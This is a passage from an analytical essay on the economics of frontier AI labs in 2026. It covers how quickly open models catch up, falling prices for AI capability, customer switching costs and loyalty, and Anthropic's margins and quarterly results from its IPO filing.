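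Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with every generation of models. This somewhat overstates the trend, since open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview and then 4.8 and 6 months to match the two agent models. The average lag measured by Epoch AI grew slightly over roughly the same period. The findings are compatible, because open models can match each landmark model sooner while the frontier also advances faster.

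The real lag is probably longer than these figures. Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, which raises its score more than its usefulness. In August 2026 the open model Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, but they preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better software around it. Labs also finish models well before they release them. GPT-4 was ready 218 days before its release, so comparing release dates understates OpenAI's lead.

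However, the lag may be shortest in coding, the most lucrative field and where Anthropic built much of its business. According to the newsletter Interconnects, open models are likely to stay close behind in coding because public code is plentiful and a computer can check whether a program works.

An individual lab faces more dangerous competition from the other labs, which are much less than four months behind. On Epoch AI's index, the top-scoring model on the market changed at least four times between the start of February and late April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex took the lead on February 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on February 19, GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on April 23. Google's lead lasted two weeks. Each new leader was less than two points ahead of the last, well within the index's margin of error, so the labs were practically tied. By June, Anthropic's Fable 5 led the Artificial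 Analysis index. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on its own index in November.

### The DeepSeek shock

On January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss any company had ever suffered (Nicolas 2026, *The moat is moot*). R1 ranked second among the 105 models that Epoch AI tracked and rivaled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost. Many investors concluded that good models would soon need far fewer chips.

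Chip stocks recovered, and R1 turned out to be further behind than its rank suggested, trailing o1-preview by 12.1 points in Cloutier and colleagues' tests. An improved version caught up in May 2025, but by then OpenAI and Google had released better models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cloutier and colleagues say nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but the American labs' revenue kept growing quickly.

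The investors who panicked in January 2025 were wrong about chips, but they had seen a real problem for the labs early. By August 2026 the commercial threat was more serious. The open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue, and some startups were replacing closed models with open ones. Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume OpenAI had sold through its developer interface at the end of March. The comparison favors Fireworks because OpenAI's figure is several months older.

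### Old capability gets cheap while the newest keeps a premium

The price of a fixed level of AI capability falls fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill over three years. That cost fell by an average of 47 percent a quarter, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall per year. The annual fall was 7- to 10-fold for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

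In their best-known example, the cost fell much faster than average. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. At the average rate, the cost would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists earlier results ranging from a 3-fold fall in price per year on one mathematics benchmark to a 1,000-fold fall at some levels of performance. Benchmark questions also leave out the retries and human checking that real work requires. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that investors' subsidies may explain some of the decline.

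The cost falls fastest when models first reach a new level of capability, by 66 percent a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 32 percent a quarter, or about 5-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. This fall in price fits the commodity argument for old models, but companies may still be able to charge a premium for the newest one.

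Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues more optimistically that open models are less of a threat to the frontier labs than they appear, because the labs' own models also become cheaper at each level of performance. The science example supports this, since OpenAI made both models. But matching a rival's cost only keeps a lab in the market. To earn an excess profit on old capability, it would have to serve that capability at a lower cost than everyone else.

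Prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy many companies' models, show how large the premium is. Nicolas collected figures for January and October 2026:

| | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of closed models, per million tokens | $1.21 | $0.52 |
| Average price of open models, per million tokens | $0.28 | $0.084 |
| Closed price divided by open price | 4.3 | 6.2 |
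| Closed price minus open price | $0.93 | $0.44 |
| Open models' share of tokens | 32% | 70% |
| Closed models' share of spending | about 90% | 72% |

Nicolas emphasizes that the price ratio rose, and argues that nobody would pay six times as much for an interchangeable product. That is convincing evidence that the models differ, but weaker evidence of a growing advantage, because a lab has to cover its costs in dollars and the premium in dollars fell by more than half. Multiplying January's prices by the token shares gives the closed models about 90 percent of spending, so they also lost a good part of the market. Total token sales grew fast, by 37 percent in October alone, so the closed models' revenue on OpenRouter may still have risen.

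Developers on OpenRouter can change models unusually easily, so they are probably quicker to switch than most customers. Nicolas reports that Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of corporate buyers' AI spending rose from 67 to 86 percent in a year.

### How old the models are that earn the money

More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue came from models that were at most six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in charts* (Azhar, 2026), which draws on the company's prospectus. In 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, a Chinese account of a SemiAnalysis panel, one analyst put the share of third-quarter revenue from models released since April at about 80 percent. The other 20 percent came partly from large companies that buy through Amazon's cloud and switch more slowly than startups because they have to approve each model internally.

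Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45 percent more than in the second, according to Mowshowitz. Revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion, so the first quarter brought in about $4.8 billion, all of it from models released before April. Those models brought in about 20 percent of third-quarter revenue, or $3.4 billion. Their sales therefore fell by about 30 percent in half a year, while the company's total revenue more than tripled.

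Customers pay far more for the newest model than an open one would cost. This gives its developer pricing power, but that power doesn't last long. If Anthropic had stopped releasing models in March, it would probably have kept more than $3.4 billion of quarterly revenue, since some customers moved to its newer models only because they were available. But it would also have had to compete against GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 with models half a year out of date.

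A company can have a durable advantage even if its products are quickly replaced. Phone makers, like AI labs, earn most of their revenue from recent models, and some have been very profitable for many years. Their advantage is whatever lets them make the next phone better than a rival's, or keep customers who would otherwise compare phones. An AI lab's advantage also has to outlast any single model.

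### Whether a company can simply stay ahead

Nicolas thinks a lab doesn't need the durable advantage that critics look for, because it can move from one temporary lead to the next. Open models need about four months to catch up, but Anthropic and OpenAI release a new model roughly every eight weeks, so the original is no longer the best model on sale by the time a copy arrives.

Comparing a lab only with open models overstates its pricing power. A lab that is four months ahead of the open models but level with two other labs can charge more than the open models do, but it still has to compete on price with its equals. Some participants in the SemiAnalysis panel described OpenAI's position in October 2026 this way, and expected the company with the second-best model to have a smaller share, lower margins and a continuing price war. Others on the panel thought that OpenAI's sales force, long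 contracts and customers' habit of using several models would protect it. The ranking of labs can also reverse. Mowshowitz attributes part of Anthropic's third-quarter slowdown to a period when its models were less impressive relative to OpenAI's.

Each lead also costs money. Suppose that a new model costs $5 billion to develop, and that being ahead is worth $2 billion a month in extra profit for four months. The winner earns $8 billion, for a net gain of $3 billion. A lab with only an even chance of winning can expect to earn $4 billion, which is less than the model costs. If rivals catch up in two months instead of four, even a lab that is certain to win loses $1 billion. If the race is profitable on average, labs have a reason to spend more on the next round, until the added spending uses up the profit. Anthropic's spending on computing, which includes serving customers, was already close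 to $10 billion in the third quarter and was growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI.

A series of leads gives a company a durable advantage if each lead makes the next one more likely or less expensive to win, in a way that rivals cannot buy. Without such an advantage, a lab that has built the best model five times, through skill or luck, is no surer of leading a sixth time than it was the first. Several labs could still earn excess profits by taking turns in the lead if nobody else could afford to enter the market. The labs would then have a durable advantage as a group, but investors would be wrong to value any one of them as the permanent winner.

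Anthropic thinks one lead could produce the next through recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to design and train better AI. Mowshowitz describes this as the core business plan in its prospectus, under the name "closing the loop". Anthropic says in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. That is an odd thing to write if the company believes its present lead will last, even though prospectuses tend to describe risks in strong terms.

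In a video for investors, which Willison transcribed in November, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown attributed the company's advantage to "compute multipliers", discoveries that let a lab train the same model with less computing. A fourfold multiplier reduces the computing a model needs from 100 units to 25. Multipliers combine, so a fourfold and a threefold discovery together reduce it by a factor of twelve. Brown called this advantage hard to replicate and expects it to grow faster once Claude can find multipliers by itself.

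There is good evidence that AI already speeds up work at Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Brown said that moving Claude to a new type of chip once took dozens of engineers several months, but that the company's Mythos model did it for AMD's chips in three days. An increase in code does not mean an equal increase in progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts closing the loop at an unspecified future date, "20XX?". Jack Clark, another co-founder, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

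The theory has two weaknesses as an explanation of a durable advantage. First, a compute multiplier is a research idea, and rivals have so far copied research ideas within months. Second, competitors can use the tools too. Willison reported that, according to figures OpenAI published in September, its median researcher's daily use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 worth in late August. If research becomes five times faster at every lab, the labs' ranking may not change.

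The case for Anthropic is stronger if the best models stay inside the company. A lab could then use a model in its own research for several months before any rival could buy access to it or copy its answers. Even a constant lead would become more valuable if research sped up. At five times the old pace, a four-month lead would equal 20 months of progress at the old pace. Followers would have to speed up just as much to keep the gap from growing.

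If this were already happening, the leader should be pulling further ahead. But Epoch AI's figure for the average lag of open models has grown by only one month, the time they need to match a landmark model has fallen, and Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI in the same summer that AI was writing most of Anthropic's code.

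## Whether customers stay

Rivals with equally good models can take a lab's profits only if its customers are willing to leave. Five barriers might keep customers from leaving: the effort and expense of switching, network effects, learning from customers' data, brand, and distribution through products people already use.

### The cost of switching

Suppose a company pays $100 a month for an AI model, and a rival offers an equally good one at the same price. Switching would take $600 of engineers' time. If the company plans one year ahead, its supplier can raise the price to just under $150 a month without making the switch worthwhile.

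This power does not necessarily make the supplier rich. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), a survey of the theory, describes a pattern of early bargains followed by high prices. If two labs know that a new customer will later overpay by $600, each has a reason to offer up to $600 in discounts to win that customer. The winner may then earn only an ordinary return over the whole relationship, because the early discounts can use up the gain from locking the customer in.

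High switching costs in AI would keep customers long after a rival offered something better or cheaper. A programmer can often change the model behind a piece of software by editing a few lines, but it takes more work to retest the software, rewrite instructions that suited the old model, and get legal and security approval for the new supplier. Ramp, which issues corporate cards and pays invoices, tracks what its American business customers spend on AI. Its *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026) describes the cost of switching between Anthropic's models and OpenAI's coding tool Codex as minimal.

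Jordan Nanos of SemiAnalysis disagrees. In 许's account of the firm's panel, Nanos treats both the slow approval of new models at large companies and the quick upgrades at startups as signs of loyalty to Anthropic. Slow approval does make switching harder, but quick upgrades are better evidence of weak loyalty, because a startup that retests its software on a new Claude model every few months can try a competitor's model at the same time with little extra work.

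Even large companies may be less tied to Anthropic than they look. About 48 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud providers, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). These providers also sell rival models, so a customer can drop Claude and keep its cloud contract.

### Network effects and learning from data

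A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as other people join, as a telephone network does. AI models have little of this, since the answers a lawyer gets from Claude don't immediately improve when another lawyer starts using it. A network effect could arise indirectly if developers wrote add-ons for the most popular assistant and those add-ons attracted more users. But Anthropic published its standard for connecting models to other software, the Model Context Protocol, and OpenAI and Google adopted it, so an add-on built on it can work with several labs' products.

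Data could also help keep customers. *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) distinguishes between across-user learning, where one customer's data improves the product for everyone, and within-user learning, where the product adapts to a single customer. The first can work like a network effect, while the second creates a switching cost.

The value of a lead in data depends on how quickly the benefit of more data shrinks. Suppose a model's error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples it learns from. If it fails at 10 percent of tasks with 1 million examples, it fails at 1 percent with 100 million. A rival with half the leader's data, 50 million examples, fails at 1.4 percent. Doubling the data is expensive, but here it lowers the failure rate by only about 0.4 percentage points.

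Writing for the investment research firm Morningstar, Kothari (2026) argues in *Here's How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Building Economic Moats* that AI labs benefit from network effects. In this account, a better model attracts more use, which generates data that the lab uses to train a still better model. Usage data also helps labs decide which tools to build, such as Claude Design and plug-ins for legal research, and these tools keep customers on the platform. Kothari thinks coding products already show this loop and expects it to spread to other jobs. As evidence, Kothari cites the rapid growth in spending by Anthropic's existing customers.

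Kothari accepts that this is not a network effect like Facebook's, and names two weaknesses. Many business contracts forbid labs from training on the customer's data. Labs also buy much of their training material from outside firms that build "AI gyms", simulated tasks that a model can practice on. If those firms own the most valuable data and sell it to every lab, no lab gains an advantage from it.

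The contract restrictions are a bigger problem than Kothari suggests. Business customers who pay by usage brought in about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). These customers provide four-fifths of the revenue, but they add little to the data loop if most of them forbid training on their data.

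A strong loop should also have protected the lab with the most users. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in December 2025, according to OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), yet Anthropic overtook OpenAI among Ramp's business customers four months later. Kothari could reply that coding data matters most for coding, where Anthropic was strong. But then SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, should have struggled to enter the market, yet the share of Ramp's businesses paying for its products rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent in October 2026 alone. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Ramp's lead economist Kharazian (2026) credits the rise partly to SpaceXAI's coding tool and expects a three-way race that pushes prices down.

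The growth in customers' spending doesn't prove that usage data improves the models, because customers would also spend more if the models had improved for other reasons. A better test would compare how fast models improve at work where labs can train on what customers do and at work where contracts forbid it. If the loop is strong, models should improve faster where training is allowed, and the lab with the most customers should improve fastest. Without such evidence, the advantage Morningstar describes is plausible, but its size is unknown.

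### Brand and distribution

A brand is valuable when buyers find it hard to judge quality. Researchers could measure its effect by showing people identical answers under different companies' names and asking what they would pay for each. The indirect evidence suggests that brand matters little to businesses. VentureBeat (2026) reported that Anthropic's share of American businesses rose from less than 1 percent in mid-2023 to 34.4 percent in April 2026, even though a rival's product was far better known. Anthropic's own reputation also did not guarantee sales of its next model, Fable. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* found that fewer businesses than expected adopted it after its launch.

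Distribution puts a product where people already are, so an employee who has Microsoft's Copilot inside Word may never look for another assistant, even a better one. Rike and Buchanan (2026) wrote in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* in November that Copilot was "beginning to block Claude in the enterprise". This barrier mostly favors Microsoft and Google, which own the software that office workers use.

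The strength of Google's distribution is hard to measure from payments. Only 4.5 percent of Ramp's businesses paid Google for AI in January 2026, but Ramp counts card and invoice payments, so it can miss AI bundled with other software. OpenAI's distribution comes from ChatGPT, which the company says people bring from home into their workplaces. Anthropic still passed OpenAI, though OpenAI might have lost more ground without that distribution.

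### What 900 percent retention means

Net revenue retention is what a fixed group of customers spends now divided by what it spent a year earlier. Anthropic's was about 900 percent in the second quarter of 2026, up from 500 percent in the first, according to 许. Kothari puts the best software companies at 120 to 140 percent. In June, before the prospectus came out, PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's figure at 140 to 170 percent.

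It is easy to mistake this for loyalty. Imagine a lab with only two customers:

| | A year ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Customer A's spending with the lab | $100 | $0 |
| Customer B's spending with the lab | $100 | $1,800 |
| Customer B's spending on all AI | $100 | $6,000 |

The two customers' combined spending rose from $200 to $1,800, so net revenue retention is 900 percent. But one of them left, and the lab's share of the other's AI budget fell from 100 to 30 percent. If the remaining customer, B, pays by the month, it could also leave at short notice.

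To judge loyalty, investors would also need to know how many customers leave, how each customer divides its budget and how long the contracts last. Before the filing, Rolfes said in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* that user retention and contract duration were the figures to look for.

About 4 percent of businesses cancelled with Anthropic each month, and nearly the same share cancelled with OpenAI, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, which covers January 2026. At that rate, about 61 percent of customers remain after a year (0.96¹²). Retention could still be 900 percent if those customers spent about 15 times as much as before. The increase could be smaller if the customers who left were small, which is likely, because Ramp counts a firm with one subscription the same as a firm that spends millions.

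Usage per user has grown enough to hide the loss of many users. Weekly requests to OpenAI's most advanced models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between April and November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With that increase, OpenAI could have lost 71 percent of its active business users and still handled as many of these requests as in April. This average also excludes anyone who stopped using the product.

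*Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) attributes the 900 percent figure to customers who started small. A company that spent $10,000 on a trial and now spends $90,000 has made Claude part of its work, but it can't repeat that ninefold increase for long. The figure also predates the third-quarter slowdown.

Kahn found in the prospectus that most of Anthropic's business customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than three months of revenue at the second quarter's pace. Anthropic is trying to get longer commitments by offering lower prices to customers who sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend. Such deals create a switching cost, but Anthropic pays for it with the discount, much as Farrell and Klemperer's theory predicts. OpenAI is also offering discounts to Anthropic's customers,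 according to 许.

About 11,900 Anthropic customers spend more than $100,000 a year, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). 许 gives 1,900 that spend over $1 million and 250 that spend over $10 million. The company also depends less on its largest customers than it did. Two customers each provided 12 percent of revenue in 2025, while none provided more than 10 percent in the first nine months of 2026. The top five still provided about a quarter, so revenue depends heavily on whether those five stay. Anthropic will also lose some revenue whether or not customers want to stay, because 5 to 7 percent of recent revenue came from customers whom Anthropic later found to be breaking its rules, according to Lorica.

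### How businesses divide their spending

Ramp's monthly AI Index measures the share of its business customers that pay each lab. *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (Ramp, 2025) shows OpenAI far ahead in October 2025. *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (Ramp, 2026) shows Anthropic leading by 2.9 percentage points in June 2026.

| Month | Pay Anthropic | Pay OpenAI | Source |
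|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% | Ramp |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% | Ramp |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% | Ramp |
| June 2026 | 42.4% | 39.5% | Ramp |
| September 2026 | 43.7% | 40.6% | Kharazian |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | Kharazian |

Both labs' figures jump by about seven points between April and May, probably because Ramp revised its data or method, so the earlier and later rows are not comparable. Ramp's customers may also differ from American businesses in general.

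OpenAI lost a large lead in six months, but few of its customers left. Anthropic's share of businesses rose 20.1 percentage points between October and April, while OpenAI's fell 3.5. Most of Anthropic's new customers were adding a second supplier. In January, 79 percent of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, and 16 percent of all businesses paid both, double the share a year earlier. In October, the two labs' shares added up to 85.4 percent, but only 56.8 percent of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6 percent paid both. That is at least 64 percent of Anthropic's customers.

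These companies have already done most of the work of switching. They have approved both suppliers, and their staff know both products, so they can move work from one lab to the other without cancelling anything. Such a move would not change the customer counts or the departure rate.

Model-serving platforms such as OpenRouter make this easier still, because software can route each request to the cheapest model that does the job. In June, 5.8 percent of the businesses that spent money on AI used such a platform, up from 4.5 percent in January. Of those users, 96.4 percent also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Ramp concludes that open models are not replacing the labs, which is true of the number of customers. But a lab can keep a customer and still lose much of that customer's next project, and platform users are the heaviest users, spending a median of $248 per employee in June against $10.59 for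 all businesses that buy AI.

About 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the two labs' revenue from Ramp's customers, according to Kharazian, and many are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. They have the skills to compare models and spend enough to make comparing them worthwhile. They could also all cut back at once if venture funding dried up.

### The third-quarter slowdown

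Observers disagree about whether Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 shows weak customer loyalty. Mowshowitz blames weaker products, pointing out that users disliked three successive models (Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5), that Fable had problems with data retention, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer.

Astra can explain only a small part of the slowdown, because OpenAI released GPT-6 in early September, when most of the quarter was over. The top 1 percent of spenders had already cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10 percent in August, Fortune (2026) reported from Ramp's data. Frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53 percent in early August to 45 percent by September. Customers were moving to cheaper models in general, which supports Damodaran's point about open models better than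 the theory that they left Anthropic for OpenAI.

Falling prices also slow revenue growth even when no customers leave. The average price businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September. At the lower price, a customer has to use 69 percent more tokens to spend the same amount. The shortage of computing capacity that Damodaran mentions would also have held back revenue, even if every customer had stayed.

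The share of Ramp's businesses that were Anthropic customers rose from 42.4 to 43.7 percent over the quarter. So the slowdown came from how much customers spent, and there is no sign that they left in large numbers. That is only mildly reassuring for an investor, since a lab with usage-based prices loses revenue as soon as a customer sends its work elsewhere. In October, Ramp's customers increased their token spending by just 0.5 percent with Anthropic and 2.1 percent with OpenAI, although Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

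### Consumers

People who use a chatbot at home have less reason to shop around. They pay a flat fee or nothing, so a cheaper model saves them little, and they have no department that compares suppliers. Most of their questions are easy enough for several models to answer well, so they keep using the same app out of habit.

ChatGPT can also save facts about its users and draw on their earlier conversations, which is an example of what Hagiu and Wright call within-user learning. A person who has told ChatGPT about their health, job and family gets more relevant answers from it than from an equally capable rival without this information. Switching becomes harder with every conversation, but a user can copy the most useful facts into another chatbot in a few minutes. OpenAI could measure the effect by taking similar users with memory switched on and off and comparing how many still use ChatGPT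 a year later.

Claude's position suggests that quality alone doesn't win consumers and that their habits matter too. Its models have often been among the best on the market, yet in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, the Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott called Claude "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform." Still, ChatGPT's position is not secure. Its market share had fallen below 50 percent by June 2026, according to *AI's free-for-all era may be coming to an end* (Nolan, 2026). That doesn't prove that users left, since rivals may have attracted new people or become a second app on the same phone.

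Consumers are probably harder to lure away than businesses, but each brings in much less money. A loyal ChatGPT user who never pays still costs OpenAI money, unless the company can earn from them in another way. It may be trying to do that with ChatGPT Wallet, announced in November, which lets its agents make purchases.

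## What serving customers and training models costs

A loyal customer adds to a lab's profit only if they pay more than the lab spends to serve them. Critics and defenders of the labs have argued for years about whether customers do, in large part because the two sides count different things as the cost of serving them.

### A lab's income statement, line by line

Imagine a lab that earns $100 and has five kinds of cost:

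| Line | Amount | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $100 |
| Inference for paying users | $25 | $75 |
| Inference for free users | $20 | $55 |
| Computing for training and research | $50 | $5 |
| Salaries, marketing and offices | $20 | −$15 |
| Stock pay | $15 | −$30 |

The gross margin is 75 percent if the lab counts only paying users' inference as a direct cost, 55 percent if it also counts free users' inference, and 5 percent if it counts training and research as well. The operating loss is $30 in every case.

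Accountants usually leave training out of gross margin because a model costs the same to train whether it answers a million requests or a billion. The cost of serving free users is harder to classify. If a free plan is a trial that leads people to subscribe, its cost resembles an advertising expense. But OpenAI started showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Free users who see ads bring in revenue, so the computing used to answer them looks more like a direct cost.

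Many companies also publish an "adjusted" result that excludes stock pay, which would halve this lab's loss to $15. Paying employees in shares uses no cash, but it gives them part of the company that other shareholders would otherwise own. Without stock pay, an employer would have to offer higher salaries, so it is a real cost.

Labs don't all classify these costs the same way. According to an April 2026 report in The Information, quoted by the AI industry newsletter Obsolete, OpenAI counts inference for free users as a direct cost by default, while Anthropic lists it separately as an operating expense. Both companies had gross margins of around 40 percent in 2025, but if the report is right, OpenAI's figure accounts for more of its costs than Anthropic's does.

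### Anthropic's results by quarter

Anthropic's first public filing covered the period to the end of June 2026, and an amendment on November 2 added the third quarter. The revenue and operating results below come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), which quotes the amendment. The computing costs come from *Anthropic* (2026), a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. The first-quarter figures were calculated by subtraction.

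| Billions of dollars, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 | 33.24 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 3.39 | 5.56 | 9.86 | 18.81 |
| All other operating costs | 3.01 | 5.03 | 7.66 | 15.69 |
| Operating result | −1.67 | +0.97 | −0.57 | −1.26 |
| Adjusted operating result | about −0.6 | about +2.2 | about +2.5 | about +4.2 |
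| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 | $1.77 |

These interim figures are unaudited, but several readers of the filing agree on them. Williams (2026), who read all 421 pages of the first version, gives the same revenue for the first two quarters in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*. Third-quarter revenue was slightly above the $16.8 billion the press had reported in October.

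Anthropic blames the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than computing under its multi-year contracts, and on a $2.0 billion charge for matching its employees' donations to charity. The donation charge, which used no cash, is larger than the $1.5 billion swing from profit to loss, though headlines emphasized the computing. Without the charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8 percent of revenue, the same margin as in the second quarter.

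Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the adjusted margin, which leaves out donations and stock pay, fell from 19 to 15 percent. Computing took a larger share of revenue than before, and the ordinary margin held steady only because stock pay took a smaller share. Nolan also found that contract discounts and lower prices on new models reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, slightly more than the operating loss.

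In July, SemiAnalysis's *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) forecast a third-quarter profit of more than $1 billion. The forecast missed the reported operating result by more than $1.5 billion, but it was about right for the underlying business before the donation charge, which an analyst could hardly have foreseen.

### Why an $80.7 billion loss came with positive cash flow

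Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly from convertible notes. In the same six months, its operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

A lab might borrow $1 billion and let the lender swap the debt for 100 million shares. At $10 a share, those shares are worth as much as the debt. If the share price rises to $50, they are worth $5 billion. A lab that records such debt at its current value then has to raise it to about $5 billion on its books and report a $4 billion loss, although it has paid out no money.

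| Billions of dollars | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Revalued notes and similar instruments | 72.39 | 21.94 |
| Other items | 7.67 | 0.79 |
| **Net loss** | **80.75** | **23.29** |
| Cash from operations | +3.93 | about +2.7 |

Cape Fear Advisors described the same entry from the investor's side before the filing came out. When Amazon reports a gain on its Anthropic investment, Anthropic records a matching charge.

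The charge reflects a cost to Anthropic's other shareholders, but the fully diluted share count already includes the shares the notes will convert into. An investor who values the company on that count and also treats the $72.4 billion as a loss counts the same cost twice.

Positive cash flow has limits as evidence. Leaving out stock pay, donations and the revalued notes, Anthropic made $1.62 billion from operations in the first half. The other $2.3 billion of cash must have come from sources such as interest on its savings, customers paying in advance, or bills it had not yet paid. Much of that cash would stop coming in if Anthropic stopped growing. Anthropic also spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment, because its suppliers own most of the computers it uses and charge it over time. The Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO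 filing* (2026) puts the computing and infrastructure payments due in the next twelve months at $70 billion, compared with $18.8 billion of computing costs in the first nine months of 2026.

### How the same company can have margins of 85, 52 and 41 percent

The figure of $2.08 in the table is Anthropic's own measure, which it calls compute efficiency. It divides revenue by all spending on computing and infrastructure, including training. Lorica reports that the figure was about 40 cents in early 2025, and Tully puts it at just under 70 cents for the last quarter of that year. To turn the ratio into a margin, subtract the cost from each dollar of revenue:

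*margin after all computing = 1 − 1 ÷ revenue per dollar of computing*

That gives 52 percent for the second quarter of 2026 and 42 percent for the third.

The 85 percent is the margin on inference alone. Joey Brookhart of SemiAnalysis cited it on the firm's panel about the prospectus, according to 许, and The Information used it too, in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If it applies to the second quarter, each $100 of Anthropic's revenue went to the following:

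| Use of $100 of revenue, second quarter of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Inference, at an 85 percent margin | $15.00 |
| All other computing, mainly training and research | $33.10 |
| Staff, stock pay, marketing and everything else | $43.50 |
| Operating profit | $8.40 |

Anthropic's 85 percent inference margin is compatible with its 8 percent operating margin because it spent most of the money left after inference costs on new models and staff. On average, customers paid almost seven times what it cost to answer them. This is strong evidence that Anthropic's sales as a whole are not below the cost of inference, although it may serve some customers at a loss.

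Brookhart also gave a "compute margin" of 41 percent. The term suggests the margin after all computing costs, which was 52 percent in the second quarter, 45 percent in the first half and 42 percent in the third quarter. The third-quarter figure is closest, but the panel took place six days before Anthropic published that quarter's costs. SemiAnalysis may have used its own estimate of the quarter or counted an additional cost. 许 warns readers not to treat the panel's margins as interchangeable.

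Anthropic's computing has become more profitable. Its second-quarter revenue was almost 15 times that of a year earlier, while its spending on computing and infrastructure was four times as high. The panel credited better hardware, software and models. By the panel's figures, a megawatt of power used for inference brought in about $16 million last year and now brings in more than $60 million.

The panel drew its most optimistic conclusion from incremental margins, which measure how much of each additional dollar of revenue a company keeps. Brookhart put Anthropic's incremental operating margin at 40 percent and said few businesses could do better. The filing supports that figure, since revenue rose by $6.8 billion from the first quarter to the second and the operating result improved by $2.6 billion, or 39 percent of the added revenue.

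A week later, the amendment showed how unstable the 40 percent figure was. From the second quarter to the third, revenue rose by $5.4 billion, but even without the donation charge, the operating result improved by less than $0.5 billion, or about 8 percent. Computing costs rose by 80 cents for every extra dollar of revenue, up from 32 cents in the previous quarter. Some of that spending may pay off later, but a forecast that assumes 40 percent will continue relies on one unusually good quarter.

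### The dispute over the first profitable quarter

In May 2026 Anthropic told investors that it expected its first operating profit, $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion, in the second quarter. Analytics Drift, a technology newsletter, objected that the projected profit left out stock pay and that a temporary discount had made it possible. SpaceX, which rents computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, charged less in May and June while Anthropic moved onto its machines.

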